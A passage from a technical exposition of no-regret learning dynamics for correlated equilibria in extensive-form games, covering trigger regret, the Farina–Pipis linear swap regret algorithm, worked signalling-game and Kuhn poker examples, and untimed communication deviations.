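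The mixed deviation leaves this vector unchanged. For example, half of the 0.1 at B4 stays there and one sixth of the 0.3 at B3 moves to B4, which gives 0.1 again.

### The bound and the cost of a round

Let $|\Sigma|$ be a player's number of sequences and $D$ the difference between its highest and lowest possible payoffs. Farina and colleagues prove that, whatever the other players do, the trigger regret of this algorithm satisfies

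$$
\text{Trigger-Reg}(T)\;\le\;2D\,|\Sigma|\,\sqrt T .
$$

If the player draws a single plan from $x^{(t)}$ in each round instead of using the whole mixture, the bound rises by $D\sqrt{8T\log(1/\delta)}$ and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The increase is small because the deviations are linear, so the drawn plan has the same expected gain from every deviation as the mixture, and the errors largely cancel over time.

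When all $n$ players use the algorithm on a game tree with $|H|$ nodes, the record of play after $T$ rounds is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an $\varepsilon$-approximate EFCE with

$$
\varepsilon = D\;\frac{2|H|+\sqrt{8\log(n/\delta)}}{\sqrt T}.
$$

In the limit, play converges to the set of EFCEs with probability one.

Each round takes time of order $|\Sigma|^2$, plus the time to find one stationary distribution per information set. The player with 20 cards has 41 sequences, so a round takes a few thousand basic operations, plus finding the stationary distributions of 20 two-state chains. Apart from sampling error, the bound guarantees average trigger regret of at most $0.1D$ after about 670,000 rounds. Blum and Mansour's method applied to plans guarantees low swap regret, but it would need the stationary distribution of a chain with a million states in each round.

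### The first algorithm and its experiments

*No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Celli, Farina and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, uses a different algorithm called internal counterfactual regret minimisation (ICFR). In each round, ICFR draws a complete plan from the top of the tree down, including moves at information sets that the plan itself makes unreachable.

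In the small tree, an internal-regret algorithm picks the move at A. Suppose it picks 1. The plan can still reach B and C, so each has its own internal-regret algorithm. The plan can no longer reach D, so an external-regret algorithm reserved for the case "1 at A" picks the move there. The player never makes that move, but it is needed to estimate what a player who was told 1 would have earned by going to D.

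Celli and colleagues proved that play converges to the set of EFCEs with probability one, but they gave no rate. They tested ICFR on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel and Battleship, with up to 10,000 rounds and 50 random seeds per game. Each player in their three-player Leduc game has 3,294 information sets and 7,687 sequences. The largest gain from any trigger deviation fell roughly in proportion to $1/T$, but more slowly on Battleship.

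They also compared ICFR with earlier algorithms for NFCCE, since every EFCE is an NFCCE. Those algorithms could not reach an error of 0.1 within 24 hours on a Leduc game with 1,200 information sets. ICFR took about nine hours on a Leduc game with over 9,000. They describe the total payoffs from 100 runs on a two-player Goofspiel game as "not too far" from the best possible.

The evidence on speed therefore comes from two different algorithms. In experiments, ICFR converged faster than $1/\sqrt T$. The 2021 algorithm has a proven rate of $1/\sqrt T$, but Farina and colleagues report no experiments with it.

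It is also unclear who first found uncoupled dynamics that converge to an EFCE. Celli and colleagues present ICFR as the first, but Gordon and colleagues had already written in 2008 that their method handles extensive-form regret in polynomial time and leads to an EFCE. Their conference paper gives the matrices for these deviations, but it does not spell out a learner or a fixed-point routine for trees, which are the main contribution of ICFR.

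### Saddle points for two players

Before ICFR, two methods from 2019 by Farina, Ling, Fang and Sandholm computed an EFCE in two-player games without chance moves. Both search directly for the mediator's weights $\xi$. The problem is the EFCCE saddle point with trigger deviations in place of coarse ones:

$$
\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\;\max_{i,\,Ia,\,y}\;\Big(\sum_{z\in Z_I}u_i(z)\,\xi_i(Ia;z)\,y[z]\;-\sum_{z\in Z_{Ia}}u_i(z)\,\xi[\sigma_1(z),\sigma_2(z)]\Big).
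$$

According to Celli and colleagues, the first method solves this problem by subgradient descent, and the second uses a regret-minimising algorithm for the same setting.

Unlike the learning dynamics, these methods need a central computer with access to both players' payoffs. They also rely on the compact description of $\Xi$, so they don't work for games with chance moves or more than two players. ICFR and the 2021 algorithm also work for such games, because each player works only with its own strategy.

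### Coarse triggers need no Markov chains

For EFCCE, the same reduction applies with one trigger per information set. Let $\lambda_K$ be the weight of the trigger at $K$ and $y_K$ the strategy that follows. A mixture of coarse trigger deviations turns the entry for move $b$ at information set $J$ into

$$
\phi(x)[Jb]=\Big(1-\sum_{K\preceq J}\lambda_K\Big)x[Jb]+\sum_{K\preceq J}\lambda_K\,x[\sigma_K]\,y_K[Jb],
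$$

where $K\preceq J$ means that $K$ is $J$ or lies above it. Setting $\phi(x)[Jb]=x[Jb]$ and solving gives

$$
x[Jb]=\frac{\sum_{K\preceq J}\lambda_K\,x[\sigma_K]\,y_K[Jb]}{\sum_{K\preceq J}\lambda_K}.
$$

Every term on the right-hand side is known by the time the calculation reaches $J$, so each entry is a weighted average. If all the weights in the denominator are zero, any split of $x[\sigma_J]$ works. The entries at $J$ no longer depend on one another, because refusing at $J$ has the same result whichever move the player would have heard.

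For example, if "at A, play 1, then 3 or 5" and "at B, play 4" each have weight 1/2, the formula gives $x[A1]=1$, $x[C5]=1$, and $x[B3]=x[B4]=1/2$.

*Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* introduces a closed form for these fixed points. It concludes that EFCCE's per-round work is closer to NFCCE's than to EFCE's.

### Faster learning when everyone uses the same rule

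No algorithm can guarantee average regret that falls faster than $1/\sqrt T$ against arbitrary opponents. In self-play, where all players run the same kind of algorithm, opponents change their strategies gradually, so their behaviour is more predictable. An optimistic algorithm uses recent payoffs to forecast the next ones. Its regret bound is larger when its forecast errors are larger, and smaller when its own choices change more. Since one player's forecast errors come from changes in the other players' strategies, the two effects can cancel when all players' bounds are added up.

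In the reduction to fixed points, the optimistic algorithm chooses deviations but the opponents respond to strategies, so the argument works only if a small change in the deviation causes a small change in its fixed point. Showing this was the main obstacle for the 2022 paper *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics*, because extending earlier techniques directly gave a bound that was exponential in the size of the game. The paper made the bound polynomial by analyzing the small Markov chains more closely, and the resulting error falls as $T^{-3/4}$.

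In 2023 Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm improved this to cumulative trigger regret of order $\log T$, so the record of play is an EFCE up to an error of order $\log T/T$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of one in a million takes $10^{12}$ rounds at the rate $T^{-1/2}$, $10^8$ at $T^{-3/4}$, and about 17 million at $\log T/T$.

Pollatos and Marchesi trace the logarithmic bound to the formula for the fixed points. The stationary distribution of a Markov chain is a ratio of sums of products of its transition probabilities, and all the terms are positive. At A in the example above, the formula is

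$$
x[A1]=\frac{q}{p+q},
$$

where $p=1/2$ is the probability of moving from 1 to 2 and $q=1/3$ that of moving from 2 to 1. If $p$ and $q$ each change by at most 10 per cent, $x[A1]$ changes by a factor of at most $1.1/0.9\approx1.22$, however small $p$ and $q$ are. A formula with subtraction can be far more sensitive. For instance, $1/(1-m)$ doubles when $m$ rises from 0.98 to 0.99.

Building the fixed point down the tree preserves this positive form. No comparable local formula is known for the fixed points of general linear deviations, so the proof does not carry over directly. Pollatos and Marchesi obtain logarithmic regret for those deviations with a different stability argument.

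### Behavioural deviations

Morrill and colleagues (2021) began from a different family, behavioural deviations. As Farina and colleagues describe it, a behavioural deviation has a separate rule at each information set for turning the recommended move into the move played. Morrill and colleagues used families of these deviations to classify equilibrium notions on game trees, and paired each notion with learning dynamics whose average regret falls as $1/\sqrt T$. They also identified a set of deviations, called blind counterfactual deviations, against which ordinary counterfactual regret minimisation has no regret in games with any number of players.

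Trigger deviations are not behavioural in this sense. One example is "if told 2 at A, play 1, then play 3 at B or 5 at C". A player told 1 at A can also reach B, and should obey the recommendation there. A behavioural deviation has only one rule for B, so it cannot make the player obey there after being told 1 and always play 3 there after being told 2.

Triggers, in turn, cannot reproduce some behavioural deviations, such as the one that plays 1 when told 2 at A and then swaps 3 and 4 at B. To apply it, the player needs the recommended plan's action at B even though that plan never reaches B, and the mediator in an EFCE does not give that recommendation.

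Morrill and colleagues nevertheless suggested that every equilibrium defined by one class, the causal partial sequence deviations, is an EFCE. If so, players could also learn an EFCE using this different set of deviations. When Farina and colleagues wrote in 2021, Morrill and colleagues had told them the proof was still incomplete.

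## The Farina–Pipis algorithm for linear swap regret

A player with no trigger regret can still miss an easy gain, such as copying the good student's signal in the signalling game. No trigger deviation can do this copying, because a trigger deviation changes moves only at one information set and below it, and neither type's information set is below the other's. The copying rule is linear, so a learner with low regret against every linear rule cannot keep missing the gain. Farina and Pipis showed in 2023 that a player can achieve such low regret on any game tree with perfect recall, in polynomial time per round.

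Let $X$ be the player's set of sequence-form strategies. The player's linear swap regret is

$$
\max_{A}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\langle u^{(t)},\,Ax^{(t)}-x^{(t)}\big\rangle ,
$$

where the maximum runs over all matrices $A$ that map $X$ into itself, meaning that $Ax$ is a valid strategy whenever $x$ is. A linear correlated equilibrium (LCE) is a distribution over joint plans from which no player gains by applying such a matrix to its recommended plan. If every player has low average linear swap regret, the record of play is an approximate LCE.

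In a simultaneous-move game, a plan is a single action, and a linear map is a matrix whose columns are probability distributions over actions. Every function from actions to actions can be written as such a matrix, with a single 1 in each column, so linear swap regret is the same as swap regret, and an LCE is an ordinary correlated equilibrium. In a tree-form game, many functions of the whole plan are not linear in the sequence form.

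In the fixed-point reduction of Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, the player must run an external-regret algorithm over the matrices and find a fixed point of each matrix the algorithm proposes. Both tasks require a manageable description of the set of matrices. The set's definition imposes one condition for every strategy $x$. Checking only the plans is enough, since every strategy is a mixture of plans, but the player with 20 cards has over a million of them.

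### All linear maps in polynomially many constraints

The strategy set is $X=\{x\ge 0: Px=p\}$, where each row of $P$ holds the coefficients of one sequence-form equation. For the small tree from the first section, $P$ has five rows and ten columns.

Different matrices can describe the same map. Every strategy on the small tree satisfies $x[A1]=x[B3]+x[B4]$, so adding the column for A1 to the columns for B3 and B4 and setting the column for A1 to zero leaves $Ax$ unchanged. The column could be added at C instead, but adding it at both B and C would count it twice. Repeating this from the top of the tree down clears every column except those of the terminal sequences, after which the player never moves again.

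Farina and Pipis prove that, once the columns have this form, the linear maps from $X$ to itself are exactly the matrices that satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
P A_{Ia} &= b_I &&\text{for every terminal sequence } Ia,\\
A_{\sigma} &= 0 &&\text{for every other sequence } \sigma,\\
\textstyle\sum_{J} b_J &= b_I &&\text{over the sets } J \text{ next after } Ia,\text{ for every nonterminal } Ia,\\
\textstyle\sum_{J} b_J &= p &&\text{over the sets } J \text{ where the player moves first},\\
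A &\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $A_\sigma$ is the column for $\sigma$. Each information set $I$ has an extra unknown vector $b_I$, which gives the contribution of the columns at and below $I$ to the requirement $Py=p$.

On the small tree, the constraints give $b_A=b_D=p$ and $b_B+b_C=p$, so the column for each of actions 7, 8 and 9 is a complete strategy. A plan that starts with action 1 uses one column for action 3 or 4 and one for action 5 or 6, so the two must sum to a strategy, but the column for 3 or 4 need not be a strategy by itself.

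One solution sets $b_B=p$ and $b_C=0$. The columns for 5 and 6 are then zero, and the columns for 3 and 4 are complete strategies, such as "2, then 7" for action 3 and "1, then 3 or 5" for action 4. Under this deviation, a player whose plan has 3 at B starts with action 2, and a player whose plan has 4 at B starts with action 1. The move at A depends on a recommendation further down the tree, which no trigger deviation allows.

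For the player with 20 cards, the description has 40 nonzero columns of 41 entries each and 861 equations. In general, the number of constraints grows as $|\Sigma|^2$, where $\Sigma$ is the player's set of sequences. The theorem also holds for maps from a strategy set to any other bounded polytope. It covers affine maps too, because the entry $x[\varnothing]$ always equals 1 and can supply any constant term.

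### The induction on the tree

Every matrix in the description maps strategies to strategies, which is easy to check. For the plan "1, then 3 or 5", the output is $A_{B3}+A_{C5}$, which is nonnegative and satisfies $P(A_{B3}+A_{C5})=b_B+b_C=p$. It is harder to prove that the description includes every linear map that does this. Farina and Pipis work up from the bottom of the tree, showing at each information set $I$ that the description covers all linear maps from strategies at and below $I$ into the set $\{y\ge0:Py=b\}$, for any vector $b$.

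1. Suppose no information set of the player follows $I$. A strategy at $I$ is then a probability distribution over its moves. Playing one move for certain outputs that move's column, so every column must belong to the target set, and any mixture of such columns then belongs to it too.
2. Suppose some moves at $I$ lead to further information sets. The columns for terminal moves must again belong to the target set. For the other moves, the proof adds the column to the columns of one information set that follows, as with A1 and B.
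3. Suppose several information sets follow the same move, as B and C follow action 1. The output is then the sum of a piece that depends on the strategy at B and one that depends on the strategy at C. The proof has to show that each piece separately maps into a set of the same form, with vectors $b_B$ and $b_C$ that add up to $b$.

The last step uses the fact that the player can choose its strategies at B and C independently. If the strategy at C stays fixed while the one at B varies, the total must still satisfy $Py=b$, so the contribution of B's piece to $Py$ is a constant, $b_B$.

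Each piece must also be nonnegative, but so far only their sum is guaranteed to be. Suppose B's piece can contribute as little as −0.2 to some output entry, while C's piece always contributes at least 0.2. Adding 0.2 to that entry's row in both B columns and subtracting 0.2 in both C columns makes both contributions nonnegative. The total doesn't change, because the entries at B and the entries at C have the same sum.

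Finally, no entry of $A$ exceeds 1. For any sequence $\sigma$, some strategy $x$ has $x[\sigma]=1$. All columns of $A$ are nonnegative, so each entry of $Ax$ is at least the corresponding entry of the column for $\sigma$. Since $Ax$ is also a strategy, its entries are at most 1, and so are the column's. The matrices therefore form a bounded polytope, as gradient methods require.

### One round of the algorithm

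Farina and Pipis use projected gradient descent as the external-regret algorithm. They work with losses, which are payoffs with the sign reversed. In each round the player holds a matrix $A^{(t)}$ and one of its fixed points $x^{(t)}$, and then:

1. plays $x^{(t)}$ and observes the loss vector $\ell^{(t)}$;
2. forms the loss matrix $L^{(t)}=\ell^{(t)}(x^{(t)})^{\top}$, whose entry in row $\sigma$ and column $\tau$ is $\ell^{(t)}[\sigma]\,x^{(t)}[\tau]$;
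3. computes $A^{(t)}-\eta^{(t)}L^{(t)}$, where $\eta^{(t)}$ is the step size, and replaces it with the nearest matrix in the polytope, which becomes $A^{(t+1)}$;
4. solves a linear program for a strategy $x^{(t+1)}$ with $A^{(t+1)}x^{(t+1)}=x^{(t+1)}$.

The loss matrix $L^{(t)}$ has rank one and is all the player needs to evaluate any deviation after the fact. The deviation $A$ would have incurred loss $\langle\ell^{(t)},Ax^{(t)}\rangle$, which is the sum of the entries of $A$, each multiplied by the matching entry of $L^{(t)}$.

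Suppose the student starts with the identity matrix, which changes nothing. She plays "X if good, Y if bad" against a professor who accepts only X. With each type weighted by its probability of 1/2, a good student who sends X earns 2 and a bad one who sends X would earn 3, so the losses are −2 and −3, and sending Y has loss 0. With step size 0.1, the gradient step adds 0.2 or 0.3 to four entries of the matrix. The table shows the two rows that determine the bad student's signal, and its columns correspond to the recommendations in her plan.

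| | Good: X | Good: Y | Bad: X | Bad: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | | | | |
| Bad sends X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad sends Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **After the gradient step** | | | | |
| Bad sends X | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Bad sends Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **After the projection** | | | | |
| Bad sends X | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.95 | 0.125 |
| Bad sends Y | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.825 |

After the projection, each of the two "Good" columns sums to 0.05 and each of the two "Bad" columns to 0.95, so the bad student's signal probabilities always add up to 1. The good student's rows return to their previous values. The new matrix changes the bad student's recommendation of Y to X with some probability, and it also starts to copy the good student's signal.

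At a fixed point, if the good student sends X with probability $g$, the bad student sends X with probability $(6+g)/7$. The small change in the matrix has raised the bad student's probability of sending X from 0 to at least $6/7$. The equations do not determine $g$, so the linear program may return any value for it. The regret guarantee holds whichever fixed point the player uses.

The top-down construction of fixed points for trigger deviations fails for linear deviations because entries higher in the tree can depend on entries further down, as in the deviation that uses the move at B to choose the move at A. The linear program instead solves for the fixed point over the whole tree at once.

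### The regret bound and the cost of a round

Projected gradient descent has regret of order $DL\sqrt T$, where $D$ bounds the distance between any two points in the set and $L$ bounds the size of the loss matrices. With entries between 0 and 1, two matrices are at most $|\Sigma|$ apart. If the losses also lie between 0 and 1, the vectors $\ell^{(t)}$ and $x^{(t)}$ each have length at most $\sqrt{|\Sigma|}$, so the loss matrix has size at most $|\Sigma|$. With step sizes $1/\sqrt t$, the linear swap regret after $T$ rounds is therefore

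$$
O\big(|\Sigma|^2\sqrt T\big),
$$

whatever the other players do. Constants aside, the player with 20 cards needs about 280 million rounds to guarantee average regret of 0.1, compared with about 670,000 for trigger regret.

A computer can only approximate the projection. Farina and Pipis show that an error of order $t^{-5/2}$ in round $t$ adds only about $|\Sigma|$ to the total regret. They compute the projection with the ellipsoid method on a semidefinite program with about $|\Sigma|^2$ variables, where each test of a candidate point takes about $|\Sigma|^6$ steps. The whole round takes time of order

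$$
|\Sigma|^{10}\,\log|\Sigma|\,\log^2 t .
$$

For 41 sequences, $|\Sigma|^{10}$ is about $10^{16}$, while a round of the trigger algorithm takes a few thousand steps plus the work on the small Markov chains. Farina and Pipis prove that the time is polynomial but did not try to make the exponent small. They call both gradient descent and the ellipsoid method arbitrary choices, since any efficient external-regret algorithm can run on the same polytope.

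In Bayesian games, chance first assigns each player a private type. Farina and Pipis report that Fujii, working at the same time, found an algorithm specialised to these games whose regret grows only logarithmically with the number of types. Their own regret bound is polynomial in that number, because each type adds information sets to the tree.

### The student who copies

The copying rule in the signalling game has the following matrix $M$, which Farina and Pipis write without the empty sequence:

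| | Good: X | Good: Y | Bad: X | Bad: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sends X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good sends Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad sends X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad sends Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows repeat the first two, so the bad student sends the good student's signal. This deviation raises the student's payoff from 3.5 to 5 under the EFCE with delayed recommendations.

The fixed points of $M$ are the strategies in which both types send X with the same probability. If a learner's matrices settled on $M$, she would signal the same way whatever her type, and the professor would learn nothing from the signal.

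In this game the LCEs are exactly the NFCEs. Farina and Pipis state this without proof, but the proof is short. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the probabilities that the professor accepts a good and a bad student when everyone follows their recommendations. The bad student could copy the good one and be accepted with probability $\alpha$, so every LCE has $\beta\ge\alpha$. The professor earns $6+2\alpha-3\beta$, which is then at most $6-\alpha$. He could earn 6 by rejecting everyone, which is a constant and hence linear deviation, so he must earn at least 6 in every LCE. Therefore $\alpha=0$, and then $\beta=0$.

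The student must also gain nothing by always sending X or always sending Y. Since she currently earns nothing, the mediator can never recommend that the professor accept either signal. The professor is therefore always told to reject both, so any swap of his plans has the same effect as a constant deviation. The student earns nothing whatever she does. No swap of plans helps either player, so the distribution is an NFCE.

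The stronger test rules out the better outcome. Every LCE has a total payoff of 6, compared with 10 in the EFCE. In this game, learners who never regret failing to copy do worse than two players who obey a mediator that can hide the good student's signal from the bad one.

### The chain of inclusions

Five notions from the previous sections now form a chain:

$$
\text{NFCE}\subset\text{LCE}\subset\text{EFCE}\subset\text{EFCCE}\subset\text{NFCCE}.
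$$

Matrices give a uniform proof. In the table, $N$ is the number of the player's plans, and $y$ is a strategy for the part of the tree where the deviation replaces the player's strategy, and is zero elsewhere.

| Notion | Matrices that must not gain |
|---|---|
| NFCE | Every $N\times N$ matrix $S$ whose columns are probability distributions over plans |
| LCE | Every matrix $A$ on sequences that maps $X$ into itself |
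| EFCE | $M_{Ia\to y}$: column $Ia$ is $y$, columns below $Ia$ are zero, the rest come from the identity |
| EFCCE | $M_{I\to y}$: column $\sigma_I$ is the identity's column plus $y$, columns at and below $I$ are zero, the rest come from the identity |
| NFCCE | $C_y$: column $\varnothing$ is $y$, all other columns are zero |

**NFCE and LCE.** Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the player's $N$ plans. If $A$ maps $X$ into itself, each column of $AV$ is a strategy and hence a mixture of plans, so $AV=VS$ for some matrix $S$ of the kind in the first row. Applying $A$ to the recommended plan therefore gives the same expected payoff as applying $S$, which is a random choice among functions from plans to plans. In an NFCE, none of these functions increases the player's expected payoff, so $A$ doesn't either.

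**LCE and EFCE.** The matrix $M_{Ia\to y}$ maps $X$ into itself, as Farina and colleagues showed when they introduced trigger regret. Every trigger deviation is therefore a linear deviation.

**The two coarse notions.** The section on coarse correlation proved the last two inclusions by adding up inequalities. In matrix form, the step from EFCE to EFCCE is

$$
M_{I\to y}\,x-x\;=\;\sum_{a}\big(M_{Ia\to y}\,x-x\big),
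$$

where $a$ runs over the moves at $I$.

The step from EFCCE to NFCCE is

$$
C_y\,x-x\;=\;\sum_{I}\big(M_{I\to y_I}\,x-x\big),
$$

where $I$ runs over the sets at which the player makes its first move, and $y_I$ is the part of the full strategy $y$ at and below $I$.

Each of these inclusions is strict in some games. The signalling game separates EFCE from LCE. Earlier sections gave a coarse equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors that is not an EFCE, and an NFCCE of the signalling game in which a bad student would refuse to obey once she learned her type. Separating LCE from NFCE requires a more complicated game.

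The behavioural deviations of Morrill and colleagues do not fit into the chain. Farina and Pipis note that copying is not a behavioural deviation, because a behavioural rule at the bad student's information set can use only the move recommended there. Conversely, some behavioural deviations use unreached moves, which the sequence form does not record.

### An LCE that is not an NFCE

Farina and Pipis found their example by computer search. Player 1 has two information sets, A and B, with moves A1, A2, B1 and B2. Player 2 also has two, Q and W, each with moves $l$ and $r$. Neither player moves twice in any play, so each has four plans. The mediator draws one of five joint plans uniformly at random. The last two columns show how much more player 1 would earn with the first move than with the second, given player 2's plan.

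| Player 1's plan | Player 2's plan | Player 1 earns | A1 instead of A2 | B1 instead of B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1 | $Q_l, W_l$ | 50.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| A1, B2 | $Q_l, W_r$ | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |
| A2, B1 | $Q_l, W_l$ | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| A2, B2 | $Q_r, W_l$ | 0 | −0.75 | −27 |
| A2, B2 | $Q_r, W_r$ | 0 | −0.25 | −27.5 |

The swap that replaces both "A1, B2" and "A2, B1" with "A1, B1" and leaves the other plans unchanged gains 50 in the second row and 0.5 in the third. Farina and Pipis give the gain as 50.5, the sum of the two. Each row has probability 1/5, so the expected gain is 10.1, which raises player 1's average payoff from 20.2 to 30.3. The distribution is therefore not an NFCE.

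The swap is not linear. As vectors, the plans satisfy

$$
(A1,B1)+(A2,B2)=(A1,B2)+(A2,B1),
$$

and a linear map would preserve this equation. The swap turns the left side into $(A1,B1)+(A2,B2)$ and the right side into two copies of $(A1,B1)$.

Farina and Pipis solve a linear program over the polytope to verify that no linear deviation is profitable, but in this game we can check this by hand. Player 1 moves first at both A and B, so the constraints require $b_A+b_B=p$. The columns for A1 and A2 therefore put the same total weight $\theta$ on the moves at B, and the columns for B1 and B2 put the remaining $1-\theta$ there. So the new move at B depends on the recommendation at A with probability $\theta$, and on the recommendation at B otherwise. The same holds for the new move at A, with a separate weight. We therefore only need to check deviations that choose each move based on one recommendation.

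For the move at B, obeying gives $50.5+50.5=101$, the sum of the last column over the rows in which player 1 plays B1. If player 1 sees only the recommendation at B, no rule does better, because playing B1 after hearing B2 would add $50-27-27.5=-4.5$. If player 1 sees only the recommendation at A, the best rule is to play B1 after A1 and B2 after A2, which gives 100.5. For the move at A, obeying gives 1.5, and no rule based on one recommendation gives more. Player 2 also cannot gain from the corresponding deviations.

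Player 1 profits only by combining the two recommendations. If Player 1 hears only B2, three rows are possible, and playing B1 would greatly lower the payoff in two of them. If Player 1 also hears A1, only the second row is possible, and playing B1 there gains 50.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

Farina and Pipis compared their algorithm with the trigger-regret algorithm on Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game in which each player holds one card and there is a single round of betting. Their version has 13 card ranks instead of the usual three, and three players. The game tree has 22,308 leaves, and the players have 156 information sets and 315 sequences in total. Each player therefore has 52 information sets, 105 sequences and a matrix with 105 × 105 = 11,025 entries.

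Farina and Pipis used Gurobi to compute the projections and the fixed points. Instead of the theorem's decreasing step sizes, they tried constant steps of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and kept 0.1, which did best. They also used Gurobi to measure the linear swap regret, by finding the best matrix in the polytope for the play so far. All the code ran on a laptop in about 12 hours. For 105 sequences, $|\Sigma|^{10}$ is about $1.6\times10^{20}$, so the worst-case bound is a poor guide to the running time in practice.

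Average trigger regret fell under both algorithms. Average linear swap regret also fell under the new algorithm, but under the trigger algorithm it moved erratically, in a way that Farina and Pipis call "hardly compatible with a vanishing average regret". The experiment covers one game, and an erratic curve over a finite run does not prove that the regret never vanishes. But the result suggests that the gap between the two notions also appears when learners play a standard benchmark, not only when a mediator fixes the distribution, as in the signalling game.

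### The best LCE

Learning leads to some LCE, but we can't control which one. Farina and Pipis used the game of the picker and the setter to prove that finding the LCE with the highest total payoff is NP-hard for two players when the game has chance moves. Both players have the same payoffs in that game, so the result also holds for any weighted sum of payoffs. The hardness result extends to three players without chance moves. It does not cover two players without chance moves, the case in which von Stengel and Forges's linear program finds the best EFCE.

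The problem is in NP, by the same reasoning as for the best EFCE. The gain from a matrix $A$ depends on the mediator's distribution only through the probabilities that player $i$'s plan includes a given sequence while everyone else's plans lead to a given leaf. There are polynomially many such probabilities, so a mixture of polynomially many joint plans can reproduce them, and a linear program can check this mixture against the whole polytope of deviations.

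Farina and Pipis also conjectured that a central computer could find one LCE efficiently with a method like ellipsoid against hope. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* confirmed this the following year.

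## Linear deviations as questions to a mediator

The polytope of Farina and Pipis contains every linear deviation, but it is hard to tell from a matrix with more than a thousand entries what the player using it is doing. The weaker notions are easier to picture because their deviations can be described by when a player stops obeying. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues described linear deviations just as concretely, as untimed communication deviations. The player questions the mediator about her own recommended plan, as often as she likes and whenever she likes, provided that her questions follow a single path down her decision tree.

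### Deviations ranked by the questions they allow

Suppose the mediator holds the player's recommended plan and the player works out what to do by asking about it. The mediator deals with each player separately and fixes the joint plan in advance, so it cannot pass reports between players as it can in the communication equilibrium of Forges and Myerson. The known notions then differ only in which questions they allow:

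| Deviations | What the player may ask | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Nothing | NFCCE |
| Trigger | The recommended move at the information set she has reached | EFCE |
| Communication | One question at each information set she reaches, which may be about a different set | Private communication equilibrium |
| Untimed communication | Any number of questions at any time | LCE |
| Swap | The whole plan before play | NFCE |

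The player asks about an information set, and the mediator answers with the move that the plan recommends there. Her first question must be about a set where she could make her first move. After each answer, she may ask only about the sets that come immediately after the recommended move. In the small tree from the first section, she starts by asking about A. If the answer is 1, she can then ask about B or C, but not both.

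This restriction distinguishes an LCE from an NFCE, where she would know the moves at both B and C. It also explains the example Farina and Pipis found by computer search, in which player 1 needs the recommendations at both of her information sets but can no longer ask about one after asking about the other.

In the signalling game, a single question is enough. Under the copying rule, as Pollatos and Marchesi describe it, a bad student asks the mediator which signal it would recommend to a good student, then sends that signal.

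The student moves only once, so she does not need the freedom to choose when to ask. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every decision has at least two moves, timed and untimed deviations coincide exactly when no path contains two decisions by the same player. If each path has only one decision for a player, she can ask at most one question, and a timed player who doesn't need the answer can ignore it. With two decisions on a path, an untimed player can ask about the second before making the first. In the small tree, one linear deviation plays 2 at A if the plan has 3 at B, and 1 at A if the plan has 4 at B. To carry it out, the player asks about A, hears 1, and asks about B before moving.

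### The paired states

An untimed player has to keep track of two positions, her own place in the game and the place her questions have reached in the plan. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a new decision problem whose states are pairs. Let $I$ be the information set she has reached and $\tau$ the sequence of answers she has heard. At the state $(I,\tau)$ she has two kinds of options:

- She can play a move $a$. Her sequence of moves becomes $Ia$, her answers stay at $\tau$, and the game then takes her to her next information set, if there is one.
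- She can ask about an information set $K$ that comes next after $\tau$. She stays at $I$, and her answers become $Kc$, where $c$ is the move the mediator names.

Different orders of moving and asking can lead to the same pair. With $k$ moves and $\ell$ questions there are about $\binom{k+\ell}{k}$ orders, or 184,756 if both numbers are 10, so a tree with a separate branch for each order would be very large. Merging equal pairs turns the tree into a directed acyclic graph whose size is only quadratic in the number of sequences. Merging does no harm because a player who follows a deterministic rule reaches each pair by at most one route. Two routes to the same pair would have to split at an earlier state, where one continues with a move and the other with a question, and her rule picks only one of them.

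### The matrices and their flow constraints

Two matrices describe the player's behaviour. The entry $A[\sigma,\tau]$ is the probability that she makes the choices leading to the sequence of moves $\sigma$ and the answers $\tau$. The entry $B[I,K]$ is the corresponding probability of standing at $I$ and asking about $K$. As in the sequence form, these probabilities count only her own choices, and leave out what the game and the mediator do. The constraints are

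$$
A[\sigma_I,\tau]+B[I,K_\tau]\;=\;\sum_{a}A[Ia,\tau]\;+\sum_{K\text{ next after }\tau}B[I,K]
$$

for every $I$ and $\tau$, together with $A[\varnothing,\varnothing]=1$, $A[\varnothing,\tau]=0$ for every other $\tau$, and $A,B\ge0$. Here $K_\tau$ is the information set of the last answer in $\tau$, and the term $B[I,K_\tau]$ is zero if she has heard no answers yet.

The left side covers the two ways to arrive at $(I,\tau)$. Either she reaches $I$ having already heard $\tau$, or she is at $I$ when she hears the last answer in $\tau$. The right side covers the two ways to leave, by moving or by asking.

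Suppose a player has one decision with two moves, L and R. With probability 0.4 she plays L without asking the mediator, and otherwise she asks and plays the opposite of the recommendation. Then $A[L,\varnothing]=0.4$, $B[I,I]=0.6$ and $A[R,L]=A[L,R]=0.6$, and the remaining entries outside the first row of $A$ are zero. If the mediator recommends R with probability $x[R]$, she plays L with probability $0.4+0.6\,x[R]$.

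The same calculation works on any tree. When the mediator holds a plan $x$, its answers can follow the sequence $\tau$ only if $x[\tau]=1$. The probability that the player makes all the moves in $\sigma$ is therefore

$$
\phi(x)[\sigma]=\sum_{\tau}A[\sigma,\tau]\,x[\tau],
$$

which is the entry for $\sigma$ in $Ax$. Every untimed communication deviation is therefore linear.

### Every linear deviation is a way of asking

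The converse is harder. Given a linear map from the strategy set to itself, Zhang and colleagues construct, in three steps, matrices $A$ and $B$ that satisfy the constraints.

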